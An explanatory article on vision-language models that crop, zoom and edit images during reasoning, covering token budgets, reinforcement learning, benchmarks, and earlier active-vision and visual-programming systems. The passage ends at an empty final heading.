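# Visual reasoning models that crop, zoom and edit images while thinking

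## How a vision-language model reads an image and why it loses small details

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Since 2025, some of these models have been able to crop, enlarge or rotate an image while they reason. They write some text, call outside software to make the change, receive the result as a new image, and continue writing until they reach an answer. Researchers call this "thinking with images", a phrase that spread after OpenAI announced its o3 and o4-mini models in *Thinking with images* (2025).

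In one of the announcement's examples, a user asked the model to read the handwriting in a photograph of a notebook. OpenAI's *Réfléchir avec des images* (2025), the French edition, shows every step. The model loaded the photograph, found the handwriting upside down and rotated the picture. It then cropped the lower part, turned the crop the right way up, and answered that the note was "4th February – finish roadmap". This took about 20 seconds. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got Mind-Blowing Computer Vision Powers Like In The Movies* describes another example, in which the model zoomed in and read a sign so small that the article's writer, looking at the photograph, wondered what sign the question meant. Small details like that sign cause trouble because of the way a picture enters the model.

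### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model works on a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. Each vector represents one token, which in text is a word or a piece of a word. An image has to take the same form before the model can use it. *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) describes the usual arrangement of a vision encoder, a projection module and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. The projection module converts those vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's own tokens. The language model then processes the visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence. The language model has no further access to the pixels, so any detail the encoder missed is lost unless someone supplies it again.

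Older encoders accepted only one image size. The encoder Wu and Xie used takes a square of 224 by 224 pixels and turns it into 256 tokens, whatever the size of the original photograph. In newer models, the number of tokens grows with the size of the image. Most experiments on thinking with images use Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, as their base, usually the version with 7 billion parameters. *InSight-o3* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) equates 12.8 million pixels with about 16,000 Qwen2.5-VL tokens, which works out to one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels.

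Tokens require computation and take up room in the context, the limited amount of text and images that a model can process at once. Developers therefore set a token budget, the largest number of visual tokens allowed for an image. The software shrinks any image that would exceed this budget.

An 8K photograph, 7,680 by 4,320 pixels, takes about 42,000 tokens at 28 by 28 pixels per token. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of 16,384 tokens, 39% of that number, in the official settings of DeepEyes, an open model trained to crop and zoom. To fit, the photograph's width and height must each shrink to about 62% of their original size (the square root of 0.39), which reduces a street sign 60 pixels wide to 37 pixels. Under the limit of 10,240 tokens that Zhao and colleagues set for their own model, the sign would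 be about 30 pixels wide. With a 224-pixel encoder, it would be less than two pixels wide.

Now suppose the software crops a square of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels around the sign from the original file. The crop takes 40 times 40, or 1,600, tokens, and the sign is back to its full 60 pixels. Crop-and-zoom therefore gives the model full sharpness for a tenth of the token budget, but only in one place, which the model has to choose using the shrunken copy.

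Enlarging a crop beyond its original pixels adds no information. Zhao and colleagues give every crop at least 256 tokens, the equivalent of a square 448 pixels wide. A crop of 112 by 112 pixels would fill only 16 tokens at its own size, so the software has to stretch it fourfold in each direction. The stretched image may be easier for the encoder to process because the target covers more patches, but letters that the camera failed to record will not appear. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 99 persistent failures in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B called a crop tool but still answered wrongly. In ten of them, the crop showed the right region but the target was still too small or unclear to make out.

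There is direct evidence that shrinking an image reduces accuracy. In *Divide, Conquer and Combine*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024) marked the objects each test question was about and cropped the image at different sizes around them, so that only the amount of surroundings changed. All four open models they tested became less accurate as the crop grew. Accuracy recovered when they replaced the full 8K image with its key region, and a detailed written description of the scene helped about as much, so the models could answer the questions once they received the information in some form.

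Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger and more recent model, shows the same effect. Li and colleagues tested it on O3-Bench, their set of 345 multiple-choice questions about dense charts and maps. It answered 49.8% correctly with images capped at 1,280 by 1,280 pixels and 60.4% with a cap of 3,500 by 3,500. They also gave two models the relevant regions as separate crops alongside the full image. This raised GPT-5-mini's score from 39.0% to 67.5% but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's only from 27.4% to 35.4%, so most of the smaller model's difficulty was not in finding the right region.

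### The loop and what stays in the context

Zhao and colleagues write one complete run of a crop-and-zoom model as a sequence:

$$\tau = (z_1, v_1, \dots, z_K, v_K, z_{K+1}, \hat{y})$$

Each $z$ is a stretch of reasoning text, and each $v$ is a returned image, which the model receives after requesting an operation in its text. $K$ is the number of requests, and $\hat{y}$ is the final answer. With two crops, the order is text, crop, text, crop, text, answer. With $K = 0$, the model reasons in text and answers from the original image alone. Its accuracy in this case is its tool-free accuracy.

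To crop an image, the model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that outside software carries out. In *Mini-o3* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026), the call contains a bounding box and the name of the picture to cut, either the original or any earlier crop. The corners of the box are fractions of the image's width and height, so a box chosen on the shrunken copy fits the full-size file equally well. The 1,120-pixel square around the street sign would span about 0.15 of the width and 0.26 of the height. Li and colleagues state that their software cuts from the original image and shrinks the result only if it exceeds the size limit. If it cut from the shrunken copy, the crop would be as blurred as the overview.

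Lai and colleagues append each returned image to the context, so when the model writes the next step, it still has the question, the first view of the whole picture, its own earlier text and all previous crops. Crops of the wrong area also stay in the context and take up space.

That space runs out quickly. Lai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had 32,000 tokens of context in their setup and a default limit of roughly 12 million pixels per image. One image at that limit uses about 15,000 tokens, so two nearly fill the context. Lai and colleagues lowered the limit to 2 million pixels, or about 2,600 tokens, to make room for more turns. This makes the model's first view blurrier (the street sign would keep about 15 pixels). The loop stops when the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on context or turns. During training, Lai and colleagues allowed six turns, and Zhao and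 colleagues allowed eight.

### Chain of thought and learning from checkable answers

The reasoning text in the loop is a chain of thought, the text a model writes between the question and its answer. A language model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just written, so later steps can use the intermediate results it has written down. OpenAI had trained its earlier model o1 to write long chains of this kind, and o3 added image operations to them. Text alone cannot recover a detail that never reached the visual tokens. Li and colleagues examined GPT-5-mini's reasoning about their maps and charts when it had no search tool. The model often described, confidently and in order, how it located an item and read it off, but it got the facts of the picture wrong.

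Reinforcement learning is the usual way to improve such chains without writing example solutions by hand. The model attempts the same question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each complete attempt, including its tool calls, is called a rollout. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one and, in the simplest case, gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of rollouts that scored above the group's average becomes more likely, and the text of the others less likely. Zhao and colleagues sample 12 rollouts per question. If four are right, the text of those four becomes more likely. If all 12 are right, or all 12 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so the difficulty of the training questions matters a good deal. GRPO, the algorithm behind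 most of this work, is a version of this comparison within a group.

The method depends on answers that a program can check, such as a letter in a multiple-choice question or a number on a sign. Where the wording of a correct answer can vary, Lai and colleagues have a second language model judge it. Ma and colleagues trained two models on about 15,000 questions, rewarding only the final answer. Such a reward affects the tool calls only indirectly. A rollout that crops an empty patch of sky and then answers correctly receives the same reward as one whose crop contained the evidence. The model is also trained to produce only the text around the returned images, not the images themselves.

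### The tests

Most of the evidence about crop-and-zoom comes from three sets of questions about small things in large pictures.

Wu and Xie built V* Bench to accompany their own search method. It has one question for each of 191 photographs from SA-1B, a large collection that Meta released for research on outlining objects. Of these questions, 115 are about an attribute of an object, such as its colour or material, and usually have four options. The other 76 are about the relative position of two objects and have two options. People answered 98.95% correctly, and guessing yields about 36%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reached 55%. By April 2025 OpenAI reported 95.7% for its new models with image operations, and open models of 7 billion parameters have since passed 90%, which leaves little room for improvement on the test. The test is also small, so each question is worth about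 half a percentage point.

HR-Bench, from Wang and colleagues, has 200 multiple-choice questions on 8K images, half about the attributes of a single object and half about the relative positions of several. The model answers each question once per option, with the options in a different order each time, and the scores are averaged so that a habit of picking the first answer gives no advantage. People scored 87% and the best model of 2024 scored 63%. The 4K version crops the same images around the relevant objects. Each object therefore has the same number of pixels in both versions and only the surroundings differ, so a drop in score from 4K to 8K reflects the extra clutter and heavier shrinking.

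Lai and colleagues made VisualProbe because they found the targets in the two older sets too easy to locate. It has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for training and about 500 for testing, at three levels of difficulty, with small targets among many similar objects. *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* (2026) lists test subsets of 141, 268 and 106 questions, with the hard questions in the subset of 106. The questions are open-ended, so a model can't guess from a list of options. According to *Deep But Reliable* (2025), even people struggle to find the targets at the hard level. Mini-o3's base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 23.9% of the hard questions correctly. Mini-o3 answered 48.0%, but unlike the base model, it had trained on VisualProbe's training set.

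Scores also depend on how a laboratory runs the test. DeepEyes scores 85.6% on V* Bench in one published comparison, 83.3% in the runs by Lai and colleagues and 81.8% in those by Zhao and colleagues. Single runs varied so much that Lai and colleagues averaged 32 runs on V* Bench and VisualProbe. A lead of two or three points between separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

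| Test | Questions | Answers | Image size in pixels | Tokens at 28 × 28 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 191 | two or four options | 2,246 × 1,582 (average) | about 4,500 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 200 | options in rotated order | 3,840 × 2,160 (nominal) | about 10,600 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 200 | options in rotated order | 7,680 × 4,320 (nominal) | about 42,300 |
| VisualProbe, hard level | 106 | open-ended | 4,944 × 3,980 (average) | about 25,100 |

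The last column matters for interpreting results on these tests, because a crop can restore detail only if the model received a shrunken picture. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, typical pictures from V* Bench and HR-Bench 4K enter Qwen2.5-VL at full size. A crop from one of these can enlarge the target and remove the clutter around it, but it adds no detail that the model didn't already have. HR-Bench 8K pictures shrink to 62% on each side and the hard VisualProbe pictures to about 81%, so a crop from those does restore detail. Under the limit of 2 million pixels that Lai and colleagues chose, the typical picture in each of the four rows shrinks.

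## Active vision and foveated networks before language models

People also see only one small area in full detail at a time. The fovea, a small pit at the centre of the retina, records fine detail, and sharpness falls off quickly around it. To read a page or search a shelf, a person points the fovea at one spot after another. *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* (Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka, 2026) describes an alternation between fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot and the viewer takes in its detail, and saccades, the fast jumps between fixations.

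*Active Vision Revisited* (Aloimonos, 1993) cites an estimate that people would need a brain weighing about 30,000 pounds (nearly 14 tonnes) if the whole eye were as sharp as its centre. A token budget similarly limits how much visual detail a vision-language model can process, but shrinking an image to fit that budget blurs all of it instead of keeping one part sharp.

### Gaze depends on the task

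In the 1960s the Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus published recordings of a viewer's eye movements over Ilya Repin's painting *They Did Not Expect Him*, in which an exile returns to his family. The viewer looked at the painting for three minutes at a time, on separate days, with a different instruction each time. *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems* recounts that the viewer looked at the furniture and wall hangings when asked about the family's wealth, and at the faces when asked for the people's ages. Yarbus concluded that people look at whatever may hold useful information for the task. *Looking at Buswell's pictures* traces the approach to Guy Buswell, who recorded people looking at pictures three decades earlier.

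The original experiment had only one viewer, but later experiments have supported its finding. Fačevicová and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 people and seven instructions. Viewers hardly looked at the furniture when judging ages, remembering clothes or estimating how long the visitor had been away. They looked mainly at the visitor when estimating his absence, and mainly at the children when guessing what the family had been doing before he arrived. A statistical model identified the instruction from the viewing times more often than expected by chance. Everyone received the instructions in the same order in one sitting, so what they already knew about the picture may have affected the later viewings. *The Changing Landscape* describes another replication, in which the task changed where people looked but not how long each fixation lasted.

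### What an observer gains by moving

In the 1980s most computer vision researchers worked with whatever images they were given. David Marr's influential book *Vision* (1982) described seeing as building a complete and accurate model of a scene from a set of images, regardless of the model's purpose. Ruzena Bajcsy, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that this left out the act of looking. "We do not just see, we look," she wrote in *Active Perception* (1988). People move their heads, refocus their eyes and put on glasses to get a better view.

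Bajcsy defined active perception as a control problem in which a system should decide what data to collect next based on how it interprets the data it already has. The sensor can be an ordinary camera. In *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics*, Bajcsy (1989) gives an example from Eric Krotkov's doctoral thesis, in which he measured distance by focusing. His software took a picture, calculated the sharpness of the edges in a small window, and used the result to choose the next focus setting. Once it had found the sharpest setting, it used the lens law to calculate the distance to the object. Krotkov checked the method's predictions on more than 3,000 points.

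The idea of active vision predates the term. According to *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016), J. Martin Tenenbaum described a vision system with a computer-controlled camera in his 1970 thesis.

In "Active Vision" (1988), Yiannis Aloimonos, Isaac Weiss and Amit Bandyopadhyay argued mathematically that several standard problems are ill-posed for a passive observer but well-posed for an active one. A problem is well-posed if it has a unique solution that changes smoothly as the data change (Scott, 2011, *CSE668 Principles of Animate Vision Spring 2011*, university lecture notes). An active observer controls the geometry of the sensor, for example by moving the camera or turning a pair of eyes to follow an object.

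Take the problem of working out a surface's shape from its shading. The brightness at one point gives one equation, but the tilt of the surface there has two unknown angles, so many different surfaces produce the same picture. A passive system has to add an assumption, for instance that the surface is smooth. An observer who moves in a controlled way obtains more equations about the same surface. Scott reproduces the paper's claims for five problems:

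| Problem | Passive observer | Active observer |
|---|---|---|
| Shape from shading | ill-posed; no unique solution even with added assumptions | well-posed, linear and stable |
| Shape from outlines | ill-posed; hard to fix with added assumptions | well-posed, unique solution |
| Shape from surface texture | ill-posed; needs added assumptions | well-posed |
| Structure from a series of views | unstable and nonlinear | stable and quadratic |
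| Movement of each point in the view | ill-posed; added assumptions are risky | well-posed, unique solution |

These results are mathematical, but a robot also has to carry out the movements. Scott reports that active vision became the dominant approach in areas such as robotics and vehicle navigation, but that building a camera platform that moves accurately in real time remained difficult.

Dana Ballard of the University of Rochester was more concerned with how much computation vision requires. *Animate vision* (1991) presents gaze control as a way to greatly reduce it. A low-resolution camera can gather as much detail as one with a much higher resolution if the system can point it at the right place.

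Ballard also showed how gaze control simplifies the judgement of depth. Suppose a camera moves sideways while it stays pointed at one object. In its view, nearer things drift one way and farther things drift the other way, so the direction of drift alone shows which of two objects is closer. For an actual measurement, Scott gives the relation

$$z_P = k\,\frac{\lVert dP \rVert}{\lVert dC \rVert}$$

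Here $z_P$ is the depth of a point $P$ relative to the object at the centre of the gaze, $dP$ is how far the point shifts in the view, $dC$ is how far the camera moves, and $k$ is a constant. A point that shifts twice as far as another during the same camera movement is twice as far in depth from the object at the centre of the gaze.

Ballard also describes a saving in memory. Someone who sees a book on a desk needn't memorise its title, only where the book is, because they can look at it again.

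### The recurrent attention model

Krotkov wrote the search procedure for his camera himself. Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, had a neural network learn where to look from rewards. Earlier programs often picked regions that stood out by contrast, which mostly ignores the task. The network of Mnih and colleagues, the recurrent attention model or RAM, receives an image through a series of small glimpses:

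1. The software cuts several square patches centred on the same point. In the main experiments the smallest is 12 pixels wide and each of the others is twice as wide as the one before. It shrinks them all to 12 by 12 pixels, so the centre stays sharp and the surroundings become coarser, roughly as in the eye.
2. A small network combines the patches with the coordinates of the point into a vector $g_t$ of 256 numbers.
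3. A recurrent network, which takes its own previous state as an input, updates that state: $h_t = f_h(h_{t-1}, g_t)$. In the digit experiments the state also has 256 numbers, and they are all that the model keeps from its earlier glimpses.
4. Another network computes a position from $h_t$. The software draws the next location at random from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around that position, and the cycle begins again.
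5. After a set number of glimpses, a classifier names the object from the final state. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With three patches, one glimpse contains 432 pixel values, 12% of the 3,600 in an image of 60 by 60 pixels.

Networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error. This works for the classifier, the state and the encoding of the glimpse, and Mnih and colleagues trained those parts on the correct labels. It fails for the choice of location, because the error can't pass back through a random draw. They trained the location network with a policy gradient instead, a method that estimates from complete attempts which choices to make more likely. A policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible choice. Each attempt of $T$ steps contributes the following change to the parameters,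 and training averages the changes over many attempts:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} (R_t - b_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid s_{1:t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\Delta\theta$ for the change in them and $\alpha$ for a small step size. At step $t$, $u_t$ is the model's choice, $s_{1:t}$ is everything it has observed and done up to then, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability it assigned to that choice. $R_t$ is the reward that followed, and $b_t$ is a baseline, the expected reward at that point.

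The gradient of the logarithm of the Gaussian in step 4 with respect to its centre $\mu_t$ is $(l_t - \mu_t)/\sigma^2$, where $l_t$ is the location drawn and $\sigma^2$ is the fixed variance. Suppose the model gets 70% of such images right, so the baseline is 0.7. After a correct answer, the factor $R_t - b_t$ is 0.3, and the update moves the centre towards the location drawn. After a wrong answer, the factor is −0.7, and the update moves the centre away more than twice as strongly. As with crop-and-zoom models trained on the final answer alone, a correct answer reinforces useless glimpses along with useful ones, so the method needs many attempts to distinguish them. GRPO's group average serves the same purpose as the baseline $b_t$.

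Mnih and colleagues first tested whether the model could combine glimpses. The images were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and each glimpse was a single 8-by-8 patch, too small to cover a digit. With one glimpse at a random place, the model misread 42.85% of the digits. The error fell to 6.27% with two glimpses and 1.29% with six, about the same as the 1.35% error of an ordinary network that received the complete digit.

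In the harder tests they placed the digit at random in a larger image and scattered 8-by-8 fragments of other digits around it. They compared RAM with a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image:

| Image | Convolutional network | RAM, 4 glimpses | RAM, 6 glimpses | RAM, 8 glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 60, no clutter | 2.31% | 2.29% | 1.86% | 1.84% |
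| 60 × 60, 4 fragments | 7.83% | 7.10% | 5.88% | 5.23% |
| 100 × 100, 8 fragments | 16.51% | 14.95% | 11.58% | 10.83% |

The figures are error rates. With eight glimpses, RAM made about a fifth fewer errors than the convolutional network on clean images and a third fewer on cluttered ones. The larger advantage in clutter suggests that RAM benefited from leaving out the fragments. Reading fewer pixels explains little of the gain on the 60-pixel images, since eight glimpses contain 3,456 values and the whole image contains 3,600. Wang and colleagues later found that accuracy on photographs also fell as a crop took in more of the surroundings. RAM does save computation on larger images. At 100 by 100 pixels, eight glimpses with four patches each contain 4,608 values, compared with 10,000 in the whole image.

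The evidence is limited because the convolutional network had a single layer of 16 filters and RAM's images were digits on blank backgrounds. Learning to choose locations was also hard when Mnih and colleagues had the model pick from a fixed list of more than about 25.

They also trained a version to play a game in which a ball falls down a 24-by-24-pixel screen and the player moves a paddle to catch it. The best model caught the ball about 85% of the time. It learned to follow the ball with its glimpses although it received a reward only for catches. In preliminary tests, another version learned to stop looking once it had enough information to answer.

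RAM starts at a random location because it has no overview of the image. Jimmy Ba and colleagues added an overview in a successor model. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) describes how a separate network in that model first processes a shrunken copy of the whole image, and its output sets the initial state and the first location. Crop-and-zoom models begin in much the same way.

### Glimpses, crops and moving cameras

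A vision-language model that crops resembles RAM mainly in that each look provides limited detail and training on rewards can shape where the model looks next. It also meets much of Bajcsy and colleagues' definition of an active perceiver, an agent that has a reason for sensing and chooses what to sense accordingly. A model that enlarges a street sign to answer a question about its text has such a reason. Software that cuts every photograph into the same nine tiles would not qualify, because the definition excludes fixed routines.

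The resemblance to a moving camera is weaker, because a crop of a stored photograph can restore only detail that is already in the file. If a lorry hides half of the sign, no crop can reveal that half, but a robot could drive around the lorry to see it. Two crops of one photograph also share a viewpoint, so Ballard's method of judging depth by sideways movement can't work on them. Aloimonos described a passive observer as one that can reason at length about the images it has but cannot acquire more data about the scene. By that definition, a model working on a single photograph is passive, however many times it zooms, and so was RAM when it read digits.

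Unlike RAM, a crop-and-zoom model keeps an overview of the image in its context. RAM never receives the complete image and has to carry everything it has learned in its 256 numbers. Its glimpses therefore contain all the image information its answer could have used. A crop-and-zoom model's answer may have come from the overview, even when the crop shows exactly the right object.

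## Programs that combined separate vision tools

Between 2022 and 2024, before models learned to crop images as part of their own reasoning, several research groups combined a language model with specialist vision models. The language model planned how to answer a question about a picture, and the vision models detected objects, estimated depth or answered simple questions about a region. In most of these systems, the language model never received the image. It wrote a short program, and software ran the program on the picture.

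### Neural module networks

Building a separate procedure for each question predates large language models. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) assembled a new neural network for every question from small reusable parts, or modules.

One example question is "Is there a red shape above a circle?" A grammar parser first works out the question's structure. Two modules then produce heatmaps of the image, one bright over red things and the other over circles. A third module shifts the circle heatmap upwards, a fourth keeps only the places that are bright in both maps, and a fifth turns what is left into a yes or a no. The modules learned together from images, questions and answers, so nobody had to label the heatmaps.

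According to *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), this approach was hard to extend because researchers had to either tune the parser by hand or learn the layout through reinforcement learning from scratch. Modules trained together also often failed to learn their intended functions. By 2022, researchers could avoid both problems by having a large language model write the layout as a program that called vision models other groups had already trained.

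### VisProg

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) describes VisProg, a system built around GPT-3, a language model that accepted only text. The prompt contains example questions paired with handwritten programs, followed by a new question, and GPT-3 writes a program for the new question. For one test, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 questions and put up to 24 of these examples in a prompt.

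Each line of a program calls one of 20 modules and stores the result under a name that later lines can use. Some modules are neural networks, such as the detector OWL-ViT and the question-answering model ViLT. Others are ordinary functions that crop, count or evaluate an expression. For the question "Is the van to the left of the street sign blue?", a program in VisProg's format would look like this:

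```
BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='street sign')
IMAGE0=CropLeft(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)
ANSWER0=Vqa(image=IMAGE0, question='What color is the van?')
ANSWER1=Eval("'yes' if {ANSWER0} == 'blue' else 'no'")
RESULT=ANSWER1
```

If the photograph shows a white van to the left of the sign, the run goes as follows:

1. `Loc` sends the photograph and the words "street sign" to OWL-ViT, which returns a bounding box.
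2. `CropLeft` cuts out the part of the photograph to the left of that box.
3. `Vqa` sends the crop and the simpler question to ViLT, which returns "white".
4. `Eval` compares "white" with "blue" and returns "no", which the last line gives as the answer.

GPT-3 finishes writing the program before the first line runs, so it receives no information about where the sign is or whether there is a van. The crop goes to ViLT instead of GPT-3.

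VisProg improved modestly on ViLT alone. On a sample of GQA, a set of mostly multi-step questions about photographs, ViLT answered 47.8% correctly. VisProg reached 48.2% with one set of examples and 50.5% by voting across five runs with different examples. VisProg could also judge whether a statement about two images was true, although ViLT handles only one image at a time. It was right 62.4% of the time, while a version of ViLT trained on such pairs reached 76.3%.

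### ViperGPT and MM-REACT

Surís and colleagues used ordinary Python instead of a special format. They gave Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, a description of the available functions that included their inputs, outputs and some examples of use, but not the code that implemented them. Codex then wrote a program for each question.

In one example, the picture shows children and muffins, and the question is how many muffins each child can fairly have. The program calls the function `find` once for the muffins and once for the children. The detector GLIP returns eight boxes for the muffins and two for the children, and Python divides eight by two. Other functions call BLIP-2, a vision-language model that answers simple questions; MiDaS, which estimates depth; and GPT-3, which supplies facts that aren't in the picture.

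Python also allows loops and conditions. To find a drink without alcohol, one program locates every drink, gets its name from BLIP-2, uses GPT-3 to check whether it contains alcohol, and returns the first that doesn't. If the detector finds nothing, some of the example programs in the prompt send the question to BLIP-2 with the whole image. A program can therefore react to what the tools return, but only in ways that Codex wrote into it beforehand.

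The scores from 2023 show ViperGPT ahead of its own components and behind models trained for each test:

| Test | Task | Component alone | ViperGPT | Best model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | locate a described object | 55.0% (GLIP) | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| GQA | answer multi-step questions | 44.7% (BLIP-2) | 48.1% | 72.1% |
| OK-VQA | answer questions that need outside knowledge | 45.9% (BLIP-2) | 51.9% | 58.8% |

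*MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) turned the plan into a conversation. The planner, ChatGPT, accepted only text at the time, so it received the image's file name as a placeholder. To get information about the image, it wrote a request that began with the watchword "Assistant". Software detected this word, ran the matching vision model and added the result to the conversation as text, such as a caption, the words on a receipt, or a list of objects with the coordinates of their bounding boxes. ChatGPT could then make another request or answer. In one demonstration, the system added up the cost of a trip from several receipts.

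ChatGPT could thus read each result before choosing the next step, which is impossible when the whole program is written in advance. It still relied on descriptions of the pictures, which Yang and colleagues list as one of the system's limitations. They give examples instead of accuracy figures because they found no suitable test.

### Errors that pass down the chain

If OWL-ViT puts the box around a shop sign instead of the street sign, `CropLeft` cuts out the wrong part of the photograph. ViLT then gives the colour of whatever it identifies as a van in that crop, and `Eval` turns that colour into a yes or a no. The program runs normally, with no sign of the mistake. If the detector and the question-answering model are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. The chance that every step is right is lower still in longer programs.

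The generated program can also be wrong. Hu, Stretcu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Program Distillation*, note that programs leave out necessary steps or add needless ones, and cannot recover when a vision model returns a false result. Gupta and Kembhavi checked about 100 of VisProg's GQA answers by hand and found that incorrect programs were the largest source of error, affecting 16% of the answers. Among later systems, *PropTest* (2024) generates tests that catch errors such as a program returning the wrong type of answer, and *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning* (2025) adds a verifier for the output of complex steps.

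The list of modules also limits what the planner can do. None of VisProg's modules deals with reflections, so a question about the reflection in the van's window has to go to ViLT more or less unchanged, and the program adds little. Adding more tools makes the prompt longer, because it must describe each one, and in MM-REACT ChatGPT had room for only 4,096 tokens.

The choice of modules may explain ViperGPT's lead over BLIP-2. Surís and colleagues had selected different modules for each test. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) gave ViperGPT the same full set for every test. Its average lead on GQA and OK-VQA, 8.7 percentage points in the original setup, became a deficit of 0.8 points. They could not reproduce the original exactly, because the prompts for the individual tests were not public. But most of ViperGPT's accuracy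 apparently came from BLIP-2. A version with BLIP-2 as its only vision tool kept more than 90% of the full system's accuracy on questions with free-form answers, and did better than the full system on both multiple-choice tests.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested a system that didn't write programs. A language model generated plain-English questions for BLIP-2 one at a time, using each answer to choose the next question. This system reached 92% of the accuracy of a comparable program-writing system on free-form answers and beat it on multiple choice. The multiple-choice result may be partly because the programs crashed on 12 to 18% of those questions, a format ViperGPT's prompt was not designed for.

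VisProg and ViperGPT also did not learn from wrong answers, because neither adjusted any parameters. *Self Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* (2024) explains that learning was difficult because the kind of reinforcement learning it considers needs a detailed reward. Nobody had collected human judgements of visual programs, and a substitute measure was hard to devise. Hu and colleagues instead used the programs to train a vision-language model. They generated five programs per question, kept one that gave the correct answer, rewrote its steps as ordinary text and trained the model on that text. The model then answered without calling any tools. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) trains the vision models inside VisProg's programs, starting with programs that make one call to a vision model and working up to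 four calls.

### What inspection is worth

Despite these weaknesses, a person can check every step of these programs. The first result of the van program, for example, shows the box around a shop sign. Gupta and Kembhavi measured the benefit of such checks by looking at the intermediate results and rewording the instructions, for instance by writing "kitchen appliance" where the detector had performed poorly with "item". With a person diagnosing the failures in this way, the score on a task of naming people and objects in pictures rose from 63.7 to 75.7 out of 100, and the share of correct image edits rose from 59.8% to 66.4%.

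Surís and colleagues call the intermediate values a fully faithful interpretation of how the system reached its answer, which is right in the sense that the program does produce the answer. But the program can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. In *ViUniT*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that when such systems answered correctly, the program was wrong 33% of the time. For example, a program that ignored the street sign and asked about any van in the picture would often get the colour right. The filter in *Visual Program Distillation* selects programs by their answers, so it can let such programs through. The intermediate values also show only what each module returned, such as "white" from ViLT, and not why.

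### Visual Sketchpad

*Visual Sketchpad* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) kept the specialist tools but sent the images they produced back to the planner, which was GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, both of which accept images. The planner worked in essentially the same loop as a crop-and-zoom model and called its tools by writing Python code. This required no training, only a prompt that described the tools and gave a few worked examples.

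For photographs, the tools can draw numbered boxes around objects, colour and number the regions of a picture, make a depth map, crop, or lay one image over another. A search tool slides a window across 16 positions and returns the views in which a detector finds the object. For mathematics, the model plots functions, draws networks and chessboards, and adds lines to geometry diagrams. The geometry tool needs the code that produced the original diagram, so it would not work directly on a scanned page.

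In one published log, GPT-4o was given a V* Bench question about whether a red balloon is above or below a white one. It called the detector, which returned the picture with no boxes on the balloons. GPT-4o noted this and called the search tool, which returned several enlarged patches. Two of them showed both balloons, and GPT-4o correctly answered that the red one was lower. A program written in advance could have recovered only if it already included code for when the detector missed the balloons.

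Hu and colleagues compared each model with and without the tools. Some of the results, in per cent correct:

| Task | GPT-4 Turbo | with Sketchpad | GPT-4o | with Sketchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 52.5 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 80.3 |
| Relative depth | 66.1 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 83.9 |
| Spatial relations | 68.5 | 80.4 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| Geometry | 37.5 | 45.8 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| Maximum flow through a network | 32.8 | 96.8 | 25.0 | 66.3 |
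| Odd or even functions | 80.5 | 71.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 |

The tools helped on almost every task, but GPT-4 Turbo became worse at telling odd functions from even ones. Hu and colleagues list 257 questions for V* Bench, more than the original test has, so their scores on it are not strictly comparable with others. The software library that draws the networks can also calculate maximum flow, so the very large gains on that task may not come from looking at the drawing.

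It is also unclear how much of the improvement on photographs comes from returning images to the model. Some may come from the tools themselves, since a depth map contains information from a specialist model that GPT-4o may not have been able to work out for itself. When Hu and colleagues rebuilt VisProg with GPT-4o as both planner and question-answering model, it scored 32.4% on V* Bench, less than half of GPT-4o's score alone. This suggests that a fixed program can make a capable model less accurate, but the rebuilt VisProg also had different tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of returning images.

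The specialist vision tools remained a weak point. Two people judged GPT-4o's plans on a small sample of the vision problems and found 92.8% valid. Most errors came from tools that missed an object or from mistakes on simple visual questions. Each V* Bench question also took about 26,600 tokens and cost about 13 cents, which was expensive for the time.

### What replaced these systems

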